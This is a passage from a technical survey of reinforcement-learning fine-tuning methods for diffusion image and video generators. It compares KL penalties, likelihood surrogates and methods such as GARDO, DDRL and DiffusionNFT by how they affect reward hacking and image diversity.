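Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, change the objective instead of adding a bonus. Their method, Uni-TMPO, generates 27 images per prompt by splitting the denoising path into three branches at each of three steps. It then calculates two sets of shares that each add up to 1 within the group:

qᵢ ∝ exp(βr̃ᵢ) and pᵢ ∝ exp(sᵢ)

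Here r̃ᵢ is the standardized reward of image i, and sᵢ is the sum of the log-densities of its three random steps. In this formula, a larger β favors high rewards more strongly. Training minimizes the forward divergence KL(q ‖ p), whose gradient is

Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)∇sᵢ

The update thus makes a path more likely if its share pᵢ is below the target qᵢ, and less likely if pᵢ is above qᵢ. This is meant to spread probability over several good images instead of favoring only the best. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) uses a similar group-level forward divergence for language models.

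On FLUX.1-dev, Uni-TMPO achieved higher rewards and more diversity than Flow-GRPO for each of three training rewards. Diversity is the average cosine distance between the images' features from DINOv2, a later version of DINO.

| Training reward | Reward, untuned | Reward, Flow-GRPO | Reward, Uni-TMPO | Diversity, untuned | Diversity, Flow-GRPO | Diversity, Uni-TMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
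| GenEval | 0.647 | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.248 |
| Text rendering | 0.591 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.235 |
| PickScore | 22.604 | 24.226 | 24.301 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.258 |

Flow-GRPO lost much less variety here than in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. A KL penalty may explain the difference. Li and colleagues applied one to Flow-GRPO in nearly identical comparisons for TMPO, the predecessor of Uni-TMPO.

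Forward divergence does not fully explain Uni-TMPO's results, because the shares pᵢ come from the same Gaussian densities that make per-step entropy constant. On fresh samples, sᵢ depends only on how much noise each path received, not on how common its image is. The term pᵢ∇sᵢ averages to zero, because reversing a noise vector reverses its contribution to ∇sᵢ but leaves pᵢ unchanged. The remaining term acts like a policy gradient that weights each image by its target share qᵢ. If 26 of the 27 images share a pose and all rewards are equal, the target still gives that pose 26/27 of the probability. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a mode must appear in the group before it can receive probability.

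The softer weighting of rewards or the branching scheme may therefore explain much of the gain. In tests of TMPO, fixing the branch positions reduced a measure of the distance between latents from 0.204 to 0.121. That is still well above Flow-GRPO's −0.107, so the branching schedule cannot explain the whole gain.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether preserving variety helps a robot policy adapt. In a simulated task with two routes to a target, the policy trained with reward maximization took the shorter route in 95% of successful runs, while the Uni-TMPO policy took it in 55%. With only two possible routes, entropy was easy to measure directly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.29 for the reward-maximization policy and 0.99 for the Uni-TMPO policy. When the researchers blocked the shorter route, only the Uni-TMPO policy reached the target.

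## KL penalties computed along the denoising path

The KL penalty that may have preserved variety in the Uni-TMPO comparisons is also a common defense against reward hacking. Because the KL divergence between two models' image distributions is intractable, developers compare the models' denoising steps instead. This changes what the penalty measures and, with some samplers, which model is optimal. The penalty's effect on reward hacking is hard to judge because runs with a penalty often reach a lower reward than runs without one.

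### From images to steps

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with a policy gradient much like DDPO's and added a penalty for each denoising step. Apart from a constant that scales the reward, they maximize

E[r(x₀)] − β Σₜ E[KL(p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ‖ p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ))]

The KL term at each denoising step is the squared distance between the fine-tuned and reference models' means, divided by 2σₜ². Computing it takes one extra forward pass through the reference network per step.

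Fan and colleagues prove that this sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two models' images. The chain rule for KL divergence also shows how much larger it is. In sampling order, the probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps. Both models draw the same starting noise, so the KL divergence between their paths is exactly the sum above. One can also write the path's probability as p(x₀) · p(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀), with the finished image first. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two models and averaging over paths then gives

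Σₜ E[KL of step t] = KL(p(x₀) ‖ p_ref(x₀)) + E[KL(p(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀) ‖ p_ref(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀))]

The last term measures how much the two models' denoising paths to the same image differ. It equals the amount by which the path penalty exceeds the intended penalty, and it is never negative, which proves the inequality.

The one-step generator from the discussion of entropy shows how large the excess can be. Its outputs center on +3 or −3, depending on the sign of the starting noise. Suppose one tuned model swaps the two centers, and another always uses +3.

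| Tuned model | Effect on the outputs | KL between outputs | KL between paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers swapped | None | 0 | 18 |
| Center always +3 | One of two clusters lost | 0.69 | 9 |

The swap does not change the outputs, but its path penalty is twice that of a model that has lost half its variety.

Fan and colleagues also leave out part of the penalty's gradient. The states at which the penalty compares the two models depend on earlier steps, so the full gradient would also discourage early steps that lead to large divergences later. They omit this term to save computation and report that training works well without it. Flow-GRPO and GRPO for language models also omit it, because they add the penalty directly to the loss.

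### A bias from the starting noise

An excess penalty would do no harm if it disappeared at the optimum, as it would if the starting noise were unconstrained. The optimal distribution over paths would then be the reference distribution with each path reweighted by exp(r(x₀)/β). Because this weight depends only on the final image, the distribution of paths leading to any given image would be the same as in the reference, and the images would follow p_opt.

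But the sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that the path penalty therefore leads to a separate optimum for each starting noise:

p(x₀ | xₙ) = p_ref(x₀ | xₙ) exp(r(x₀)/β) / Z(xₙ)

The constant Z(xₙ) is large for starting noises that tend to lead to high-reward images. Those noises would become more common in p_opt, but here dividing by Z(xₙ) restores each noise's original probability. With an ODE sampler, the starting noise fully determines the image, so the optimum is the untuned model.

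The toy case of three images with rewards 1, 2 and 3 shows a less extreme version. Suppose half of all starting noises always lead to the first image, and the other half lead to the second or third.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Intended optimum, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| Optimum with path penalty, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
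| Optimum with path penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | under 0.0001 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

At the same β, the path penalty keeps the model closer to the reference, but developers usually want a certain improvement in reward and can lower β until they get it. Among all models with a given average reward, the one with the smallest KL divergence between images always has the form of p_opt. The path penalty's optimum has an average reward of 1.82 and an image KL of 0.061. An exact penalty with β = 5.2 would reach the same reward with an image KL of 0.012, about a fifth as large.

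Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias by changing the sampler used for tuning. Their "memoryless" noise schedule adds so much noise early on that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Z(xₙ) is then the same for every starting noise, and the optimum is p_opt. They also prove that this is the only schedule that lets developers switch samplers after tuning, for example to an ODE sampler, and still draw from p_opt. In a one-dimensional test, tuning produced the right distribution with the memoryless schedule but not with constant noise.

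Several existing methods use noise schedules close to this one. The original diffusion sampler, which DPOK's derivation assumes, is memoryless in the limit of small steps. Flow-GRPO's noise level, a√(t/(1 − t)), equals the memoryless schedule when a = √2. Other positive values of a also make the image independent of the starting noise in the limit, but they lose the guarantee for switching samplers.

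The schedule sets infinite noise at the start. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that in practice one has to cap the noise there and take smaller steps. Flow-GRPO trains with only 10 steps and generates its final images with 40, so some bias probably remains.

### Runs with and without a penalty

Early experiments supported using the penalty. When Fan and colleagues trained on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit" with ImageReward as the reward, the model without a penalty produced oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both ImageReward and the aesthetic score were high. *PRDP* (2024) trained on the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. DDPO, without a penalty, ended up generating similar images for all prompts, while PRDP, whose objective includes a KL penalty, still followed the prompts. The two methods also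 differ in other ways, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

Liu and colleagues found that the benefit of the KL penalty in Flow-GRPO depended on the reward. With PickScore, image quality held up without the penalty, but variety collapsed. They also report that with a suitable β, the penalized model eventually matched the reward of the unpenalized run while preserving image quality, so the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early.

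*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for SD3.5-M in nearly the same setup. All the tuned models in the table were trained using GRPO without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The paper's own method, also called GARDO, applies the penalty selectively. Diversity is the average cosine distance between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Training reward | Penalty | Training reward reached | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Diversity |
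|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 9.70 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| Text rendering | None | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| Text rendering | β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
| Text rendering | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | None | 0.94 | 6.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

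The ordinary penalty at β = 0.01 prevented the fall in both quality scores and nearly all the loss of diversity. But for each reward, the penalized and unpenalized models trained for the same number of steps, and the penalized models learned less. On GenEval, the penalized model reached 0.81 and the unpenalized one 0.94. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the penalty itself and how much from optimizing less.

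Ping and colleagues also found a benefit when they trained a FLUX.2 model on several rewards at once. A KL penalty with β = 0.001 reduced early hacking of the preference scores and slightly improved the final score on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which tunes flow models that work with discrete codes, a penalty with β = 0.01 improved most of the scores not used in training. Jena and colleagues found that whether a KL penalty or LoRA scaling worked better in DRaFT depended on the reward.

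### Hacking at equal reward

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, dispute that the penalty prevents hacking. In their experiments, the penalty slowed reward growth, but images from runs with and without it looked similarly hacked at comparable rewards. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colors, and rule-based rewards led to missing backgrounds and repetitive structures. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long training takes. The observation is qualitative and conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training with a penalty preserves quality.

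A simple model of training shows why a penalty might make no difference at equal reward. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every image by exp(ηr(x)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After k updates without a penalty, the model is

p_ref(x) exp(kηr(x)) / Z

This is exactly p_opt with β = 1/(kη), so stopping early and adding a penalty produce the same model. The argument uses exact probabilities, so one might expect similar hacking at equal reward even with an ideal penalty. Such a result therefore does not by itself indicate an error in the path KL. Real updates change the probabilities of many images together because the images share network weights, which could allow the difference that Liu and colleagues report.

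*iADD* (2026) made a more controlled comparison by measuring diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. A penalty like DPOK's reduced reward hacking but did not match the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to train on several rewards at once. Like TDPO, their method uses a critic, but it builds the critic from a copy of the diffusion model. The critic has a separate small output network for each reward, because the rewards have different scales and depend on different features of the image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing a single shared output with separate ones raised GenEval from 0.424 to 0.499 and HPSv2.1 from 0.314 to 0.344.

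SD3.5-M trained on GenEval alone often produced images without a background, even when the requested objects were correct. Adding a preference score to the reward restored richer scenes. When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP with equal weights, the model scored 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1, compared with 0.976 and 0.364 when each was the only reward.

The combination delayed hacking, but with enough training the shortcuts could still take over, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early. Once a reward is used in training, it can no longer serve as an independent gold score, and the model can still exploit any flaw that all the rewards share.

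### What an exact penalty would change

A language model can generate each text in only one way, so the last term in the chain rule is zero. The KL divergences at each token then sum to exactly the KL divergence between the tuned and reference models' distributions over texts, with no excess penalty. There is also no starting noise to bias the penalty.

Reward hacking can still occur, because even p_opt gives extra probability to outputs whose reward is too high. In Ma and colleagues' runs on Janus-Pro, weak KL penalties were among the settings that degraded the images, which suggests that an exact penalty helps if it is strong enough. The path penalty seems to behave similarly, as does the KL term in Diffusion-DPO, which Shekhar and colleagues found to reduce hacking without eliminating it.

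Severe reward hacking is possible even when the KL divergence is stable. If a share s of the reference model's images have a certain defect, and all of the tuned model's images have it, the KL divergence must be at least −log s. A divergence of 20 nats can therefore be enough to make a defect universal, even if it appeared in only one in 485 million of the reference model's images. The same is true for language models.

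The penalty's usefulness also depends on the quality of the reference model. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) tested this on simple data with a known distribution. The good reference model had a KL divergence of 0.17 from the data, and the bad one had a divergence of 0.68. Tuning the bad model with DPOK moved it even further from the data.

An exact likelihood would let the tuned model reach a given reward with less change to its images, which could prevent some incidental damage, but it would not correct the reward or the reference model. How much it would help in a large image generator is unknown, because measuring the excess change requires the intractable likelihood.

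### Penalizing only suspicious samples

GARDO argues that a KL penalty is necessary only where the reward is misleading. To find such images, it compares the training reward with two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each of the three scorers, it computes the share of the batch that an image beats. The image's uncertainty is its share under the training reward minus its average share under the other two. An image that beats 90% of the batch on text rendering, but only 20% and 30% on the other scorers, has an uncertainty of 0.65. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch.

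GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model when the divergence grows too large or after a set number of steps. This keeps the penalty from halting progress, but weakens its long-term protection. If an ordinary penalty were applied to all images and each round of training converged, k rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference, would end at p_opt with β replaced by β/k. GARDO multiplies above-average advantages by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, so good images that differ from the others count for more.

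At nearly equal GenEval scores, GARDO scored 9.27 on HPSv3, compared with 6.91 for training without a penalty. This is stronger evidence than a comparison after the same number of steps. HPSv3 is also independent of the uncertainty measure, unlike ImageReward. But 9.27 is below the untuned model's 9.70, so some hacking probably remained. Without the diversity weighting, GARDO scored 8.61 on HPSv3 and 19.98 on diversity, so the selective penalty and the changing reference model account for only part of the gain.

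GARDO also resembles training on several rewards because it uses two extra scorers. He and colleagues tested that alternative with a weight of 80% on text rendering and 10% on each extra scorer, and text rendering improved much more slowly.

A uniform penalty can make it harder for a model to learn a new skill, as happened in a counting task. The model was trained on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested on drawing ten. Its accuracy was 9% with β = 0.04, 27% with β = 0.01 and 28% without a penalty. GARDO reached 38%. The untuned model almost never drew ten objects correctly, and the uniform penalty kept the trained model close to it.

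*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that limiting the size of the drift is not enough, because a squared distance between centers penalizes changes equally in every direction, including those that improve images. The paper adds a term that preserves changes resembling the effect of classifier-free guidance, the standard way of combining predictions made with and without the prompt. On Z-Image, the paper's test model, strong guidance raised the GenEval score from 0.258 to 0.667.

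### Measuring the divergence from data

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that hacking arises mainly because the penalty compares the tuned and reference models at states the tuned model visits. As tuning proceeds, those states become unlike anything the reference model learned from, so its predictions there are unreliable.

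They tested existing methods on Cosmos2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA. After 256 iterations, DanceGRPO produced garish, overly stylized videos, and Flow-GRPO produced blurry, jittering ones. Both had higher rewards than the original model, but people consistently preferred the original's videos. In another run with a large β of 0.1, the KL divergence leveled off around the middle of training, yet noisy textures appeared later. This fits their explanation, but such textures could appear despite a stable divergence even if the reference model were reliable everywhere.

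Their method, DDRL, uses the forward divergence KL(p_data ‖ p), which averages over a dataset instead of the model's own samples. Simply substituting this into the usual objective would change the optimum to βp_data(x)/(c − r(x)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. DDRL therefore also transforms the reward and maximizes

E[−exp(−(r(x) − c)/β)] − KL(p_data ‖ p)

where c is now β log E_data[exp(r(x)/β)]. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

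p(x) = p_data(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

This is p_opt with the data in place of the reference model. In practice, DDRL replaces the forward divergence with the ordinary denoising loss on the dataset. By the same chain rule, that loss corresponds to a divergence between paths, so DDRL also relies on a likelihood surrogate.

A forward divergence only weakly penalizes bad outputs, as long as the model covers the data. A model that reproduces the data half the time and exploits the reward the other half has a forward divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. The transformed reward in this formula limits the gain from such exploits because it can never exceed zero, however high the score. The paper's simplified training loss, however, uses ordinary standardized advantages, which have no such ceiling. The two versions agree when advantages are small, but the proof does not directly cover the simplified loss.

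The evidence for DDRL is unusually extensive. Ye and colleagues report more than a million GPU hours of experiments and ten thousand double-blind human evaluations. In these tests, DDRL raised the reward, and people preferred its outputs to those of the original model and the competing methods. But when the dataset contains high-quality real videos, DDRL also gets supervised training that a pure KL penalty does not provide, which could explain part of its success.

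Ye and colleagues also report success with synthetic data. If the reference model generates that data, DDRL has the same theoretical optimum, p_opt, as training with an exact KL penalty, so any advantage DDRL still has must come from how training approaches the optimum. Comparing the two methods at equal reward, using only data from the reference model, would show how much the choice of states matters.

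## Changing the likelihood surrogate while keeping the reward

The step-by-step policy ratio and the path penalty both come from the trajectory likelihood. If that surrogate causes or worsens reward hacking, training on the same reward with a different surrogate should damage the images less. Choi and colleagues ran this comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). Their results are the most direct evidence on the surrogate's role and favor the ELBO, but most of the runs differ in more than the surrogate.

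### Four losses, two surrogates and two samplers

GenEval was the only reward in the main experiment. Choi and colleagues combined it with four training losses:

- Exact policy gradient (EPG) weights each image by its policy ratio and by its reward minus the group average. It has a KL penalty but no clipping.
- Proximal exact policy gradient (PEPG) adds another KL penalty, which keeps each update close to the model that produced the images.
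- Proximal advantage regression (PAR) trains the logarithm of the policy ratio to match the image's advantage.
- GRPO keeps its usual clipping and divides by the group's standard deviation.

With exact likelihoods, EPG, PEPG and PAR all have p_opt as their optimum.

The ELBO runs estimated the bound from the error in the predicted velocity at a single noise level, using either an SDE sampler with 40 steps or an ODE sampler with 10. Choi and colleagues tried the trajectory likelihood with only one loss, EPG. This likelihood needs an SDE sampler.

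One trajectory run also used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt:

v̂_guided = v̂_without + s(v̂_with − v̂_without)

A guidance scale s of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and Choi and colleagues use 4.5 when they apply guidance. Guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely but doubles the number of network evaluations. It raises the untuned model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63, so a tuning run with guidance starts from a much better generator.

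| Loss | Surrogate | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.240 | 4.55 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE, guided | 0.95 | 22.48 | 0.263 | 5.12 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.252 | 5.03 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 0.281 | 5.33 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 0.302 | 5.47 | 1.35 |
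| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 0.289 | 5.33 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 0.281 | 5.26 | 1.16 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 0.300 | 5.42 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 0.272 | 5.10 | 1.03 |

With EPG, using the trajectory likelihood gave a GenEval score of 0.92 and an aesthetic score of only 4.55. Adding guidance raised these to 0.95 and 5.12. Using the ELBO with an ODE sampler gave 0.96 and 5.33 without guidance. Runs with similar rewards differed considerably in quality outside the training reward, as one would expect if the trajectory likelihood made reward hacking worse.

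### How much of the difference comes from the surrogate

The two EPG runs with an unguided SDE sampler are the only pair that differs in the surrogate but not in the loss, sampler or guidance. The ELBO run had higher PickScore, HPSv2.1 and aesthetic scores but a lower ImageReward. Its GenEval score was slightly lower, so the higher scores may partly reflect weaker optimization. It was also the only one of the team's ELBO configurations that needed gradient clipping to remain stable.

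For EPG with the ELBO, switching from the SDE sampler to the ODE sampler raised the aesthetic score by 0.30 and ImageReward by 0.44. With PEPG, however, the SDE sampler gave better images. The sampler's effect depended on the loss, and the large gap between the trajectory run and the best ELBO runs cannot be due to the surrogate alone.

GRPO also allows a comparison between the ELBO and the trajectory likelihood, which Flow-GRPO uses. Choi and colleagues tested the published Flow-GRPO model, which scored 0.95 on GenEval, 22.51 on PickScore, 0.274 on HPSv2.1, 5.32 on aesthetics and 1.06 on ImageReward. GRPO with the ELBO scored slightly lower on all five. This shows that a model tuned with the trajectory likelihood can score about as well outside its training reward as one tuned with the ELBO. It does not show that the trajectory likelihood is better, because Flow-GRPO benefited from guidance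 and had different training settings.

Repeated runs narrow the gap further. Over three runs each, the ELBO with an ODE sampler averaged 0.269 on HPSv2.1 with PEPG and 0.263 with PAR, compared with 0.289 and 0.300 in the table's single runs. The guided trajectory run scored 0.263, so the ELBO has almost no advantage left on HPSv2.1. It still has a higher aesthetic score, averaging 5.35 with either loss compared with 5.12 for the guided trajectory run.

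It is also unclear whether any of these runs meets the definition of reward hacking, which requires the gold score to fall below the untuned model's. Choi and colleagues scored the untuned model's image quality on DrawBench, a general set of test prompts, but apparently scored the GenEval-tuned models on GenEval prompts.

The paper does not measure diversity either, and acknowledges that diversity metrics would strengthen its conclusions. The table's scorers rate one image at a time, so the paper's claim to avoid reward hacking does not cover diversity collapse.

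The ELBO's advantage in speed is much clearer. PEPG with the ELBO and an ODE sampler needed about 90 GPU-hours to reach 0.95 on GenEval, compared with 423 for Flow-GRPO. EPG with the trajectory likelihood reached only 0.93 after about 750 GPU-hours. Much of the saving comes from the shorter ODE sampling that the ELBO allows. The ELBO was 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with the ODE sampler, but only 1.24 times as fast with a 40-step SDE sampler.

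The experiment also suggests that clipping is unnecessary with the ELBO. With an ODE sampler, the three losses without clipping reached 0.96, while GRPO, which uses clipping, reached 0.94. GRPO also uses a different normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, but clipping brought no visible benefit.

### Does the ELBO estimate the likelihood better?

Choi and colleagues attribute the gains to a better likelihood estimate, but their own comparison of ELBO weightings is evidence against this. They trained PEPG with path-KL weighting (w(t) = (1 − t)/t), which comes from the derivation of the bound, and with two alternatives, simple weighting (w(t) = 1) and the adaptive weighting that rescales each error by its own size.

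Both runs with path-KL weighting were unstable, while the other four were stable and scored well. The path-KL weight is 99 at t = 0.01 and about 0.01 at t = 0.99, so a few samples with very little noise can dominate an update. This weighting is the closest to a true bound on the log-likelihood, so it should have done best if accuracy explained the gains.

For each weighting, one run estimated the ELBO at a single noise level and another combined all levels. Combining all levels gives a more faithful estimate, but it brought no clear improvement with the stable weightings. *Advantage Weighted Matching*, which also trains with an ELBO, likewise found that w(t) = 1 or w(t) = t worked better than the bound's own weights. It attributes this to a known mismatch between likelihood and visual quality in diffusion models.

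The same paper offers a more plausible explanation for the ELBO's speed, which is that the trajectory likelihood makes updates noisier. Both surrogates train the network to predict a direction from the noisy image xₜ. The ELBO computes the target direction from the clean image x₀. The trajectory likelihood in effect computes it from xₛ, the slightly less noisy image at the next sampling step. Both targets are correct on average, but using xₛ adds variance to every value in the target:

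κ(s, t) = (1 − t)²s² / (t²[t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²])

The extra variance is zero when s = 0 and grows without limit as s approaches t. It is 3.2 for a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4 and 8.1 for a step half as long. In the paper's test of whether such noise matters, small image models trained from scratch on noisy targets produced consistently worse images than models trained on clean targets for the same amount of training.

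The paper also proves that, for the first update on fresh samples, the expected gradients of the two surrogates differ only by a positive factor at each noise level. Switching surrogates therefore changes the variance of that update and the relative weight of the noise levels, but not the average update's direction at a given level.

The proof ignores errors from finite step sizes. It also assumes that adding noise to a finished image produces the same distribution of states as the model's own sampling path. A perfect diffusion model has this property, but training with the trajectory likelihood does not enforce it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *DiffusionNFT* that a model tuned this way could degenerate into a chain of Gaussian steps that no longer reverses the noising process. If this happens in practice, it would be a drawback of the trajectory likelihood beyond the noise it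 adds.

### An ELBO method that did poorly

The method in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, called AWM, multiplies the ordinary denoising loss of each generated image by that image's advantage:

L = A ‖v̂(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²

Minimizing L moves the network toward reproducing the image when the advantage A is positive and away from it when A is negative. The paper reports a GenEval score of 0.985 and a text-rendering accuracy of 0.96 on SD3.5-M, with far less training time than Flow-GRPO.

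Choi and colleagues could not match these numbers when they ran AWM themselves. It reached 0.89 on GenEval with an aesthetic score of 4.94, but only 0.80 on text rendering, with an aesthetic score of 4.53 and an ImageReward of −0.13. The 4.53 is about as low as the aesthetic score in the unguided trajectory run, although AWM uses the ELBO.

Their own method scored 0.94 on text rendering with an aesthetic score of 5.33, but this run also trained on PickScore, HPSv2.1 and the CLIP score, with equal weights. They do not mention giving AWM the same combined reward. If AWM trained on text accuracy alone, the reward could explain much of the difference in image quality, but not why AWM also did worse on text accuracy than in its original paper. Both AWM runs trained without guidance, so the lower text accuracy may come from the length of training or other settings.

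A high reward does not require the ELBO either. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) shows that most policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods train the network toward a target of the same form: the reference model's prediction plus an estimate of the direction in which the expected reward rises. Methods such as Flow-GRPO estimate this direction from reward values alone, which gives an unbiased estimate that becomes noisier toward the end of sampling. Lee and colleagues distributed computation according to the quality of the estimate at each step and made the limits on updates comparable across steps. The redesigned method reached 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of the estimated training compute of TempFlow-GRPO.

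### Learning from good and bad finished images

DiffusionNFT is another method that trains on finished images without recording the sampling path. It centers each image's reward on the average for the prompt, then scales and clips it to give a number q between 0 and 1. The method treats q as the probability that the image is a good example. Let v̂_old be the velocity predicted by the model that generated the image, u the current model's departure from it, and e = ε − x₀ the target velocity. The loss is

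L = q ‖v̂_old + bu − e‖² + (1 − q) ‖v̂_old − bu − e‖²

where b is a positive constant. A good image draws the prediction toward its own target, while a bad image draws the mirror image of the prediction there and so pushes the real prediction away.

Zheng and colleagues call the method likelihood-free and argue that it avoids the bias of likelihood surrogates. Expanding the squares shows how close it nevertheless is to AWM:

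L = b²‖u‖² − 2b(2q − 1)(e − v̂_old)·u + constant

The factor 2q − 1 is the reward, centered and scaled to lie between −1 and 1. At the first update u is zero, so the gradient equals that of AWM with advantage b(2q − 1), even though AWM is a policy gradient based on the ELBO and this method was derived without any likelihood. In later updates, the term b²‖u‖² penalizes the model for moving far from the one that generated the images.

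Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps and guidance to reach 0.95. Training without the bad examples led to collapse. When they trained on several rewards together, scores not used in training rose too. When Choi and colleagues used GenEval as the reward, DiffusionNFT reached 0.95, with an aesthetic score of 5.25 and an HPSv2.1 score of 0.289. These results were close to those for PEPG with the ELBO.

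### Drift in the reference model

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that fast methods of this kind are prone to reward hacking because they typically compare the current model with a reference that they update during training. If the reference follows the current model too closely, both can drift away from the original model and exploit flaws in the reward.

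Their method, centered reward distillation (CRD), starts from the same formula for the reward as DPO. Where DPO cancels the unknown constant β log Z by comparing two images, CRD subtracts a weighted average over all the images generated for a prompt. Writing R̂ᵢ for the implicit reward of image i, estimated from a difference between ELBOs, it minimizes the average of

[(rᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ) − (R̂ᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼR̂ⱼ)]²

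where the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and favor images with high rewards. Implicit rewards of 4, 5 and 6 would fit rewards of 1, 2 and 3 perfectly, because only the differences matter.

Zhu and colleagues limit the drift in three ways. They generate images with a separate copy of the model instead of the moving reference, since the implicit reward carries little information when the reference is nearly identical to the current model. They add a KL penalty toward the original model with guidance switched on, so without a reward the model would learn to imitate guided sampling. They also adjust this penalty's strength according to the reward, which allows fast progress early and restrains exploitation later. They report competitive GenEval and text-rendering results with less reward hacking, as measured by preference scores they did not use in training.

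All three changes keep the ELBO. The analysis of GARDO showed that repeatedly replacing the reference model weakens the KL penalty even when every probability is exact. A language model trained with a moving reference would have the same problem, so this way of hacking the reward does not depend on the surrogate.

### Style drift and noisy updates

If the trajectory likelihood mainly adds noise, it should change the images at random. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in Flow-GRPO. They argue that only a small part of each update improves the reward, while the rest pushes the model in random directions. Qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as style, can then drift.

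Their alternative generates two images from the same starting noise and adds a little fresh noise along the way, so the images differ in detail but share a layout. With Δx as the difference between the images and ΔR as the difference between their rewards, the method bends the velocity at every step of both paths in the direction

ΔR · Δx / ‖Δx‖²

This always points from the lower-scoring image toward the higher-scoring one and requires no likelihood. The method relies on changes to a partly noisy image carrying through to the finished one, which usually happens in practice, but not always.

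McAllister and colleagues compared the paired method with Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M, using three rewards: PickScore, prompt agreement as rated by a vision-language model, and a weighted sum of the two. They turned off the KL penalty and guidance because both can mask differences between algorithms. With the combined reward, Flow-GRPO's images changed style during training for every prompt they examined. In long runs, grid-like artifacts also appeared, faded and returned. The paired method never produced these artifacts in equally long runs.

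McAllister and colleagues infer from the fading that the combined reward penalizes the grids, but only weakly. This fits noisy updates better than exploitation, because further training should not remove grids that raise the reward. Still, the examples are hand-picked, and the team compared styles by eye.

Diversity, however, declined under all three rewards, fastest under PickScore, and at equal reward the two algorithms lost it at about the same rate. Removing the likelihood and much of the noise reduced drift and artifacts but did not preserve diversity. This loss of diversity would be expected from Jena and colleagues' lemma, which depends only on the reward.

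An ablation added the differences between the two algorithms one at a time. The scores measure prompt agreement on a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench.

| Version | After 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| With a more accurate SDE sampler | 76.74 | 82.94 |
| Also with paired image differences | 82.14 | 83.07 |
| Also with shared starting noise | 81.11 | 83.95 |
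| Also with more prompts per epoch | 82.13 | 84.25 |

Using the new sampler with Flow-GRPO's policy gradient produced almost three quarters of the improvement in the highest score. Paired differences mainly made learning faster. Some of Flow-GRPO's weakness therefore comes from how its sampler adds noise, not from the trajectory likelihood itself. The ablation does not show which change removed the grids.

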